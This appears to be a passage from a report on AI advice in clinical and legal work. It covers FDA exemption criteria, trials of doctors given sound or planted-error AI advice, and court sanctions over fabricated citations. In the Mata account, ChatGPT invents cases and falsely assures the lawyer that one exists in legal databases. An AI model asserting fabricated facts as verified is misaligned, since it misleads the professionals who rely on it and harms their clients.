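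Even complete citations, like written reasoning, may leave out what actually produced the advice, which is the defect the FDA found in the mammogram program. The FDA also recommends describing the data behind a recommendation so that doctors can compare the patients in those data with their own, but a developer who builds a product on another company's foundation model may not know what text the model was trained on.

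The argument for exemption is stronger when one document answers the question than when the advice depends on weighing several sources. If the current label gives the dose for a patient's level of kidney function, the doctor can confirm the model's answer without knowing how the model reached it. With advice based on six studies, a doctor might confirm that all six exist and are reported accurately, but still be unable to tell why the model ranked one drug above another or which studies it left out.

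An open-ended product also has trouble staying within the exemption. The developer may intend it for non-urgent questions about medication, but a doctor can ask about a patient who is deteriorating. If the product accepts pictures, the doctor can upload a photograph of a rash, which the FDA would treat as a medical image. The developer could block such requests or state narrow limits in the labelling, but the guidance gives no example of how narrow those limits must be for a product that responds to almost any question.

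Covington points out that the FDA announced the guidance as being about AI but did not address how AI products could meet the criteria. The omissions Covington lists include medical chatbots for clinicians, AI-generated prescription renewals and referral letters, and health chatbots for consumers. The FDA also gives no advice on three questions about generative models that bear directly on the fourth criterion: whether a model's written reasoning can form part of the basis for its advice, how to validate a product that may answer the same question differently the next day, and whether published validation results remain adequate after the supplier updates the underlying model. In August 2026 the agency published a discussion paper that takes a different approach to medical AI, centred on testing.

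### Published facts about predictive tools

The Cures Act test applies to software outside the FDA's device rules, whoever sells it. Another federal agency, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), acted separately through the certification of electronic health records. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need it to take part in some Medicare programmes. More than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified systems, according to government figures in Healthcare Finance News' *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final rule*.

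ONC's HTI-1 rule, finalised in December 2023, added a disclosure duty for developers of certified software that offered predictive tools, such as sepsis alerts and readmission risk scores. From January 2025, they had to make 31 "source attributes" available to users, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on the rule's repeal. These covered who built and funded the tool, its intended use and known risks, the data it learned from, how well it performed, and how the developer would maintain it. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks. The attributes overlap with what the FDA recommends under the fourth criterion, but they describe the tool in general rather than its advice about a particular patient.

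ONC proposed removing this duty in its HTI-5 rule, published on 29 December 2025, less than a year after the duty took effect. The rule is now final, and most of it takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to the Government Accountability Office's report to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* had proposed dropping 34 of the 60 certification criteria, but Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that the final rule dropped 14 and revised seven. It still removed the source attributes and the duty to manage risk.

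Nonalgorithmic lists ONC's reasons: clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and responsibility for the safety of algorithms lay with the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination. The government expects to save $1.55 billion, though that figure covers the whole rule, not just the model cards. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the proposal also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, but the cards had been in use for less than a year, which is a short time in which to demonstrate it.

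If clinicians did ignore the cards, the Cures Act test may have the same weakness, because a doctor who can review the basis of advice may never do so. The comparison is imperfect, since a doctor is more likely to read a sentence about the patient at hand than a general description of a tool. A large majority of commenters on the proposal opposed removing the cards. Some argued that the main readers were the hospital staff who buy software and oversee its safety, and those readers have time to compare a developer's claims with later results.

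Nonalgorithmic concludes that for tools outside device review, the rule against discrimination is now the only federal minimum standard. That slightly overstates the change, because a developer who wants the Cures Act exemption still has reason to describe the data and validation to doctors. But the developer normally makes the first judgment about whether its product qualifies, and the FDA's disclosure recommendations are not binding. A hospital that wants the 31 attributes will have to require them in its contract and monitor the tool's performance itself.

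Nonalgorithmic also advises hospitals to record how often their staff override the software. It cites as an example Medicare's WISeR pilot, in which AI helps decide whether Medicare will pay for certain treatments. In Texas, the software approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. Some of the difference may come from doubtful cases that the software properly left to a person. Even so, the records show that clinicians approved more than half of the requests the software had not, which a description of its training data could not have shown.

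## Experiments on what doctors do with right and wrong AI advice

The FDA exempts some software on the understanding that a doctor can review its recommendations and reject a bad one. Researchers test how often doctors reject bad advice by planting errors in it. In most of these trials, doctors work through vignettes, which are short written cases with a known answer. The researchers then compare scores under sound advice, faulty advice or none. Because the errors are planted, researchers can measure how doctors respond to them in a small trial, but they can't learn how often a product would make such errors in practice.

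### A sound model and a biased one

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Participants read case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, which included laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely it was that the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition. Each participant saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, give the example of a model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over.

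The clinicians' accuracy was 73.0% without AI, 75.9% with the standard model and 61.7% with the biased one. These figures allow a rough estimate of how good software must be before it helps. Suppose that a hospital's software behaves like the standard model in a share a of cases and like the biased model in the rest. Clinicians then do as well with it as without it when

75.9a + 61.7(1 − a) = 73.0

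which gives a = 11.3 ÷ 14.2, or about 0.80. The software must be the sound one in about four cases out of five before clinicians gain on average, because the biased predictions cost them almost four times as many points as the standard ones earned them.

The estimate assumes that clinicians would respond to any mix of good and bad predictions as they did to the equal mix in the trial. It also assumes that the biased predictions fall on cases of ordinary difficulty and that every wrong diagnosis matters equally. The share *a* is not the same as the model's accuracy, because a standard model is sometimes wrong and a biased one is sometimes right. The estimate is also imprecise. The 95% confidence intervals, the ranges of values reasonably compatible with the data, run from 0.5 to 5.2 points for the gain and from 7.2 to 15.5 points for the loss. The threshold is 58% with the largest gain and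 smallest loss in those ranges, and 97% with the smallest gain and largest loss.

An average can also obscure where errors are concentrated. A model that overdiagnoses pneumonia in very old patients might be right in nine out of ten cases across a hospital but in almost none on its geriatric ward. A doctor on that ward who cannot see how the model works has no easy way to discover this.

### Wrong advice from language models

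Jabbour and colleagues used models that made predictions about three diseases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with a generative model. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, all 44 physicians in the trial had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could choose to consult suggestions from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). One group was offered error-free suggestions, and the other was offered suggestions with clinically significant errors that the researchers had inserted. About 70% of the physicians in each group consulted the suggestions, and the group with the flawed ones scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

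The trial had no group without AI, so the gap between the scores combines the help the second group missed with the harm the errors did, and it can't show whether those physicians would have done better alone. The trial does show that a fairly long course on AI did not fully protect them from its mistakes.

Clinical experience partly protects doctors against wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3%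 to 45.5%.

The ten correct suggestions at the start imitate a doctor's experience of using a good product for months and learning to trust it. A more accurate product makes fewer errors, but its users may check each answer less closely. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, also reports that people defer to software more often when its output is harder to verify independently.

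In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured the good and bad effects of advice on the same doctors. They built CORA, a system that searches medical texts and cites passages to support its answers, much like the product in the kidney example. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 multiple-choice dermatology questions unaided, then saw CORA's answers and sources and could change their own answers. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

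The cases that matter most are those in which only the physician or only the software was right. When only the software was right, physicians switched to its answer 64.3% of the time. When only the physician was right, they kept their own answer 64.6% of the time, so they were not simply deferring to the software. Physicians improved overall mainly because there were 171 cases in which only the software was right and just 48 in which only the physician was.

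These rates give a second break-even point. If the software is right in a share p of such disagreements, gains and losses balance when 0.643p = 0.354(1 − p), or at a p of about 0.36. In the study, p was 0.78. Because the 0.36 threshold counts only disagreements, it is not comparable with the 80% from the respiratory trial. It suggests that doctors can benefit from quite fallible advice if they resist most of the errors. But Chanda and colleagues had no group that only reconsidered its answers or looked them up in a textbook, so part of the improvement may have come from a second look at the question.

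### Benefits in vignettes and in clinics

Early trials of language models found little benefit. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) compared physicians who could use GPT-4 with physicians who had only conventional resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that, among the 50 participants, the median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 working alone scored 16 percentage points above the group without it, so the physicians who had access to it could have gained considerably more than they did.

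Later trials were more favourable. LUMS, a university in Pakistan, reports that in a trial of 58 physicians there, those using GPT-4o averaged 71% on diagnostic reasoning, against 43% for those using conventional resources. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions, summarises a trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first opinion or the second, though doctors and AI together did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

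A larger study with a newer model helps to explain why. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025, updated 2026), Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues gave 101 US physicians cases based on real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. Each physician wrote treatment plans for six cases: two with conventional resources, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any tools they liked. Plans were better when AI was available, but the physicians often left out good suggestions from GPT-5.4, and their plans still scored below those of many AI systems working alone. If they had adopted all of GPT-5.4's suggestions, their plans would have scored higher than both the ones they wrote and GPT-5.4's own, because the doctors and the model missed different things.

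Wu and colleagues also examined what would happen if someone simply followed an AI system's advice. Doing so could have led to severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 37% for doing nothing. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to mention a necessary test. Checking the output works poorly against omissions because a doctor can look up only what the model mentions, such as a recommended dose.

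The best evidence from working clinics comes from Penda Health, a primary care network in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and then do an internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the clinician's notes to GPT-4o in the background during a visit. It shows a green mark if the model finds no problem, a yellow one for advice that the clinician may open, and a red pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. The clinician makes every decision. One clinical officer, Njeri, told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool helped her recognise a possible heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis.

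*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without the AI tool across 39,849 visits. Independent physicians, who did not know which visits had involved AI, reviewed a random sample of 5,666 of those visits. In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. On these figures, Penda would avoid about one diagnostic error for every 18 visits in which clinicians used the tool.

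OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis. The reviewers agreed only moderately well on what counted as an error. In the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4.3%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Penda then coached its clinicians and showed them how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their colleagues, so the larger improvement that followed reflects this campaign as well as the software.

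*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial of 9,691 patients at Penda. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval also included no difference. The results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

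Experts who reviewed the notes found appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans more often in the group with AI. Better decisions may not have changed outcomes much because most patients recover from common infections anyway, and because two weeks is too short to see the benefit of finding a problem such as a heart defect. The trial also added no incentives to use the tool, unlike the earlier campaign.

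An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the system's red alerts and judged 91.8% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the clinicians' decision about the advice was unjustified in 71.6% of cases. In these clinics, disregarding sound advice was a more common mistake than trusting the software too much, which is the problem that trials with planted errors draw attention to.

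All these trials used models older than the best available in late 2026. Newer models presumably give wrong advice less often, which makes a net benefit more likely. But the trials give no reason to think that doctors will catch a larger share of the remaining errors, or that they will keep their unaided skill over years of use.

### Whether explanations help doctors catch errors

An explanation of an individual recommendation can give false reassurance. A heatmap, for instance, marks the areas of an X-ray that most influenced a model's prediction, but it doesn't show what in those areas mattered. The doctor has to interpret them and may think of a medically sensible reason that played no part in the prediction.

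Jabbour and colleagues showed heatmaps to half of their participants. For the biased models, the maps highlighted irrelevant features, such as the low bone density of patients over 80. This was fairly good evidence that something was wrong, yet the maps raised accuracy under the biased models by only 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant. Even a faithful explanation is of little use to a doctor who does not recognise the fault it shows. Jabbour told Malcom and Smith that the clinician has to understand "what the explanation is communicating and the explanation ...".

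Citations are easier to read than heatmaps, but they can mislead in a similar way. Chanda and colleagues asked the physicians whether each passage that CORA cited supported its answer. CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters found support, compared with 65.8% of the others. When CORA was right and the physician wrong, physicians switched to its answer 76.9% of the time if they saw support and 34.0% of the time if they saw none. When CORA was wrong and the physician right, physicians kept their answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they saw no support, but in only 8 of the 23 where they saw support.

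Those last groups are very small, and the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so some may have found the answer convincing and rated its sources more favorably because of that. Chanda and colleagues suspect that many of the misleading passages were about the right disease or drug but lacked the evidence needed to settle the question. Still, these physicians did roughly what the FDA expects under its review test. They read the sources, with the relevant sentences highlighted, and 15 times they switched from a right answer to a wrong one that the sources seemed to support.

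Other trials have compared AI advice with and without an explanation. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* includes a study of neurosurgeons reading brain scans. Two studies of melanoma, a skin cancer, tested explanations designed to resemble a dermatologist's own: *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* and the later *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave radiologists written explanations from GPT-4.

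| Participants | Explanation | Change in accuracy compared with advice alone |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital clinicians with a biased model | Heatmap | +2.3 points, not significant |
| 35 neurosurgeons | Map of influential image areas | +0.8 points, not significant |
| 116 clinicians, earlier melanoma study | Dermatologist-style | No significant change |
| 76 dermatologists, later melanoma study | Dermatologist-style | +2.8 points, significant |
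| Radiologists with GPT-4 | Step-by-step reasoning | +7.2 points, significant |

The best evidence that a well-designed explanation can help comes from Spitzer and colleagues. They randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses, or step-by-step reasoning. The step-by-step group was 12.2 points more accurate than the group without AI. The researchers conclude that the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors.

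Their data support this only in part. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and in 75% when it gave only a diagnosis, so the group that saw the reasoning received better advice. The advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for this. It disappeared when they looked only at cases where all three outputs were right or all three were wrong, although this also removed cases in which the format could have made a difference. More importantly, radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about 30% of the time when they came with step-by-step reasoning and between 25% and 31% of the time when they did not. The steps may have made correct advice more persuasive without making errors easier to spot.

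The list of possible diagnoses did worse. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, radiologists followed it in 63% to 80% of cases, even though the format resembles good clinical practice, in which a doctor considers alternatives before settling on one. A format that seems to encourage scrutiny can reduce it, so a regulator would need trial results for a specific format before requiring it.

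### Warnings and second opinions

Another possible defence against automation bias is to ask doctors to commit to an answer before they see the software's. Chanda and colleagues did this with every participant. It may have helped the physicians resist wrong advice as often as they did, but the study had no group that saw the advice first, so the effect of committing first is unknown. Committing first did not protect them when the citations looked convincing.

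Warnings have better support. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians with AI training assessed six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers planted significant errors in the recommendations for three of the vignettes. One group also received warnings, which combined a general reminder of how accurate ChatGPT is on a standard test with a score and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. The score and light were based on the average rating from three AI models of different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher on diagnostic reasoning than physicians who saw the recommendations alone (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

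The trial cannot separate the effect of the reminder from that of the traffic light. If the light caused most of the effect, the physicians may have shifted some of their trust from one opaque system to three others. That could still be an improvement if the systems make different mistakes. Wu and colleagues found that combinations of models from different companies gave safer advice than one company's models reviewing their own work. The light would help less with errors that all the models share, such as those learned from the same outdated guideline.

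A green rating can also reassure a doctor too much. Penda's tool used the same colours to rate the clinicians' own decisions, and physicians who reviewed the visits found treatment errors in 68.1% of those that ended with a red rating for treatment and 33.6% of those that ended with a green one.

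## False citations in court and the lawyer's duty to check

Lawyers can check some of a language model's advice more easily than doctors can. A doctor may wait weeks to learn whether a diagnosis was right, but anyone with access to a legal database can find out within minutes whether a cited case exists. Lawyers have nevertheless repeatedly cited invented cases, so courts have had to decide what duties lawyers have to the court when they use a system that neither they nor the judge can inspect.

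### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked a federal court to dismiss the claim because Mata had missed the two-year deadline under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. His lawyers wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the two-year period.

According to Judge Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023), Steven Schwartz did the research with ChatGPT because his firm's database had limited access to federal cases. He took ChatGPT to be a kind of "super search engine". He first told it to argue that bankruptcy extended the deadline, and it did so without citing any cases. When he asked for case law, specific holdings and more cases, it made them up. Peter LoDuca, a colleague admitted to practise in that court, signed the brief on 1 March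 2023. He had read it for style and grammar but had not looked up any of the cases.

Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases and that the few they had found did not support the argument. The court could not find several of the cases either and ordered LoDuca to produce copies. On 25 April he filed excerpts that Schwartz had obtained from ChatGPT. One of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, named real judges, but its docket number belonged to another case. The excerpt began as a claim over a man's death and turned into a complaint by a different man who had lost his seat on an overbooked flight. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish".

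Schwartz had looked for *Varghese* and failed to find it. He also asked ChatGPT whether the case was real, and it replied that it was and that he could find it on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the leading legal databases. His first affidavit implied that this answer had reassured him before he filed the papers, but he later said that he had asked only after the court threatened sanctions in May, when he already suspected the truth. Either way, the answer was very weak evidence, because ChatGPT had no legal database to search.

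On 22 June 2023, Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm jointly. He also ordered the lawyers to write to Mata and to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. Because Castel had raised the matter himself, he needed to find bad faith, not just sloppy research. He found that LoDuca had acted in bad faith by signing a brief without reading any of the cases it cited, and that both men had done so by their conduct after the warnings. He wrote that the record would have looked quite different if they had admitted the mistake in March or April. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool.

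### Ayinde and Al-Haroun

In June 2025 the High Court of England and Wales considered two cases together in *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey*, with Dame Victoria Sharp (2025) giving the judgment. In the first, a trainee barrister had challenged a council's failure to house a homeless man. She cited five cases that did not exist and wrote that a statute required the council to provide accommodation during a review, when the statute says that it "may". After the council's lawyers asked for copies of the cases, she drafted a reply that dismissed the problem as "cosmetic errors". A judge ordered her and the law centre that had instructed her to pay £2,000 each.

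The barrister denied using AI for her research. The High Court thought that either she had cited fake cases deliberately, or she had used AI and her denial was untrue. Either would be contempt of court. The court decided not to bring contempt proceedings, partly because she was very junior and there were questions about her supervision, but it referred her to her regulator.

The second case was a claim for £89.4 million against Qatar National Bank and another company. The claimant, Hamad Al-Haroun, had done legal research with AI tools, and his solicitor relied on it without checking it. Of the 45 citations put before the court, 18 were to cases that did not exist. Many of the other cases did not contain the words quoted from them or did not support the argument. One invented decision was attributed to the judge who was dealing with the claim.

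Sharp held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as the National Archives' database of judgments, before they advise a client or address a court. The duty also covers research that someone else did with AI, and she compared it with a lawyer's responsibility for a trainee's work. A tax tribunal had suggested that users could reduce the danger by telling the software not to answer when unsure, but Sharp did not think this would make a material difference.

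The Bar Council, the solicitors' regulator and the judiciary had warned about invented cases by then. Sharp concluded that guidance alone was not enough and that the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers must take practical steps to make sure lawyers followed it.

### How many cases there are

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is the most widely cited list of court decisions about hallucinated material. It contained 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 that December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). By 23 November 2026 it contained 2,334, Robert reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). About two thirds of the cases are American, according to figures that Vaquill, a software vendor, took from the database in October. Charlotin told Robert that his coverage of the United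 States is especially strong because court information is easier to get there.

The rate appears to be falling. Charlotin recorded 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. He mainly credits better models and tools, and he doesn't think the total is large. Courts receive millions of filings a year, so he is probably right that judges have identified invented material in only a small share of them. But the list covers only errors that somebody noticed and a court discussed. It is easy to prove that a case was invented, but a misleading account of a real one may go unnoticed. An article in Texas Lawyer that Robert links to suggests that subtler errors may be replacing fake citations.

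Britain has fewer recorded cases. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), by the barrister Matthew Lee, listed 100 suspected and confirmed cases by October. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 that involved undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). In one, a barrister in a $21 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies relied on a ruling that AI had invented.

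### What went wrong in 2026

*Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (Will, 2026), a dispute over legal fees in Delaware's Court of Chancery, shows that a brief can misrepresent the law even when the cases it cites are real. According to Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, the plaintiffs' lawyer used an AI search tool to help draft and condense his arguments. He left the citations to a junior attorney and a paralegal and did not recheck them himself. The brief contained invented quotations and cited the cases for legal rules that were not in them. When the other side objected, the lawyer filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions.

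This lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. The firm required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and more than 200 employees had completed its training on the policy. Vice Chancellor Lori Will ordered him to pay $2,500 personally but treated the firm's safeguards as a reason not to sanction it. In *Mata*, by contrast, the firm shared the penalty. Sparing careful firms gives others a reason to adopt similar policies, though this firm's policy and training did not stop the false statements from reaching the court.

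Other lawyers also made matters worse after a warning. Masnick describes on the website Techdirt how lawyers from the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a US campaign group, filed a corrected brief that contained more fake cases. Brinsa reports that a US government lawyer blamed invented quotations on a draft he had filed by mistake and did not disclose that an AI platform had produced them. The Justice Department's misconduct office found that he had intentionally violated his duty of candour.

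A lawyer may also rely on a generative model without deciding to use one. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), a blog post, quotes a Guardian report about a senior crown prosecutor in England who cited an imaginary precedent to the High Court. The newspaper understood that the citation came from an AI response generated during an internet search. Two judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory".

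### Responsibility without an explanation of the model

None of these courts needed to know how the model had produced the false material. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a filing in an American federal court certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the law. Castel applied this rule, which long predates ChatGPT.

The American Bar Association took a similar approach in Formal Opinion 512, its ethics guidance on generative AI from July 2024. Under the opinion, lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what their tools can and cannot do, but they don't have to become experts in the technology. How much they must verify depends on the tool and the task. The opinion is advisory, since state authorities write and enforce the binding rules.

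Florida adopted a stricter and simpler rule in 2026. The Florida Supreme Court's *Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* (2026) require anyone who signs a court filing to represent that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". Courts may impose penalties for filings that violate this requirement. According to the National Law Review, the rule took effect on 15 June and also applies to people who represent themselves.

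The rule applies whether or not the signer used AI. Some local courts in Florida had required lawyers to disclose or certify their use of AI, but a separate order displaced those requirements, according to Jones Day's *Supreme Court of Florida Creates Statewide Standard for Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2026). Courts elsewhere still require disclosure. The law firm Ropes & Gray lists a Delaware case in which the judge told the parties to certify whether they used generative AI in any future filing.

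A duty to be accurate is easier to enforce than a duty to disclose AI use. A judge can establish that a case doesn't exist but often can't establish where the citation came from, as the barrister's denial in *Ayinde* showed. The Nebraska Supreme Court faced the same difficulty in *State v. Smith*, decided on 4 December 2026. According to Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #22* (2026), a lawyer admitted citing two fictitious cases, could not explain them, and said no generative AI had written that part of the brief. The court did not decide where the citations came from, but it struck them out with the accompanying arguments, referred the lawyer for possible discipline, and repeated that lawyers must verify their authorities whether or not they use AI.

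The corrected brief in *Leiske* cited real cases and no longer contained false quotations, but it still misdescribed what the courts had decided. A lawyer might argue that such a brief is "accurately cited" under the wording of Florida's rule. Rule 11 is less precise but covers the legal argument as well as the citations.

Lawyers also have opponents with a strong interest in finding their mistakes. In *Mata*, *Ayinde* and *Leiske*, the other side flagged the false citations. Some judges now expect lawyers to catch such errors. Currier, on an ethics blog, quotes an ABA Journal report that courts have admonished lawyers for missing fake citations in an opponent's filing, and that in at least two cases judges denied fees or relief to lawyers who had not reported them.

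When a lawyer advises a tenant on a lease, no opponent reads the advice. Sharp's duty to check still applies, but if the lawyer neglects it, the tenant may learn of the mistake only when a dispute arises years later, or never. The court databases contain almost nothing about this kind of work.

### How often legal research tools are wrong

Many law firms use specialised research products instead of general chatbots. Like the kidney doctor's product, these search a library of sources before answering, which should make invented cases rarer.

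In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh and colleagues at Stanford put more than 200 legal questions to tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it misstated the law or cited a source that did not support it. The tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Many of those answers cited real cases, so these are not rates of invented citations.

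The researchers ran these tests in 2024, and the products have changed since. The fall in court cases during 2026 suggests that models now invent fewer authorities, but it isn't enough to calculate a new error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI and got right. The problem still occurs in specialised tools. The UNC Law Library cites a 2026 federal appeal, *United States v. Farris*, as an example. Social Science Space notes that the AI products of Westlaw and LexisNexis appear in Charlotin's data up to December 2025, along with general chatbots. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) found that the people whose filings contained hallucinations had most often used chatbots.

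Even a low error rate matters in a document with many citations. Suppose that 2% of the citations a tool produces are false and that a brief has 30 of them. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false citation is

1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.45

or about 45%. To bring that chance below 5%, the tool would need an error rate of about 0.17%, or one false citation in nearly 600. Checking achieves much the same result. If a checker catches nine out of ten false citations, the effective rate drops from 2% to 0.2% and the chance of at least one in the brief is about 6%.

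In practice, the errors are probably not independent. A request for cases on a point that no court has decided may produce several false citations at once, as in *Mata*. At the same average error rate, fewer briefs would then contain false citations, but those that did would contain more of them.

The calculation also shows why a high average accuracy is a poor defence. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* describes *LeTennier*, a New York appeal in which the papers contained 23 fake citations and counsel told the court that 90% of the citations were accurate. The court imposed a $5,000 sanction for the fake citations. At 90% accuracy, a brief with 30 citations would contain three false ones on average, and only about 4% of such briefs would contain none.

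### What checking catches and what it misses

Checking can mean anything from looking up a citation in a database to researching the question again, because different kinds of error take different amounts of work to find.

| Error | How to find it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | Search for the citation | *Varghese* in *Mata* |
| The case is real but the quotation is not | Open the case and look for the words | *Leiske* |
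| The case does not support the argument | Read the relevant part of the case | Many of the real cases in *Al-Haroun* |
| The brief misstates a statute | Read the statute | "May" turned into a duty in *Ayinde* |
| The brief omits an important case | Research the question independently | Rarely visible in the court record |
| The brief makes the wrong argument | Ask a lawyer who knows the field | Rarely visible in the court record |

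Software can do the first check with little effort, and Charlotin has built an automated reference checker. The first four errors appear on the page, so a careful reader with access to the sources can find them without knowing anything about the model.

As in medicine, omissions are harder to find because the lawyer has nothing to look up. Leaving out a case can breach the lawyer's duty as well as weaken the argument. English solicitors must tell the court about relevant cases they know of that are likely to have a material effect on the outcome. A solicitor who relies on a model's selection may never learn of a case that should have been disclosed.

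The way a lawyer words a request can also skew the result. Schwartz told ChatGPT to argue one side and then asked for cases that supported it. Even if every case had been real, the brief might have given him a false idea of how courts treat such claims. A lawyer can also ask for the best cases against the client, which makes the results less one-sided, but the lawyer still depends on the same model to select them.

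Poor strategic judgment is the hardest failing to detect by reading a brief. A lawyer may cite 30 real cases accurately but lead with an argument the judge is known to dislike, or fight over a deadline when the client would do better to settle. Courts rarely sanction lawyers for such choices, so decisions about false citations can't be used to estimate how often AI contributes to bad strategy.

### Whether checking uses up the time saved

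Some lawyers object that AI saves them no time if they must check everything it produces. Whether this is true depends on what they would have done without AI.

Suppose a lawyer new to a subject would spend 20 hours on a brief: 6 finding cases, 5 reading them and 9 writing. With AI, the lawyer spends an hour writing requests and 5 hours revising the draft. Reading the relevant parts of 30 cases, at 10 minutes each, still takes 5 hours, so the total is 11 hours and the lawyer saves 9. Skipping the reading would raise the saving to 14 hours, but a competent lawyer would have read the cases anyway.

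The objection is stronger for a specialist who already knows the 30 leading cases and could write the brief in 9 hours. If the model cites unfamiliar cases, the specialist has to read them, so the brief still takes 11 hours with AI, 2 more than without it. These figures are invented, and a better draft or a faster way to check would change them. They suggest that AI saves the most time for lawyers who know a subject least, who are also the least likely to notice an omission or a skewed reading.

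How lawyers charge affects how tempted they are to skip checking. Under Opinion 512, a lawyer who bills by the hour may charge for time spent instructing the software and reviewing its draft, but not for the hours the software saved, so careful checking is paid. A lawyer on a fixed fee earns the same amount however long the checking takes, and so has a reason to do less of it.

### Whether lawyers should use generative AI at all

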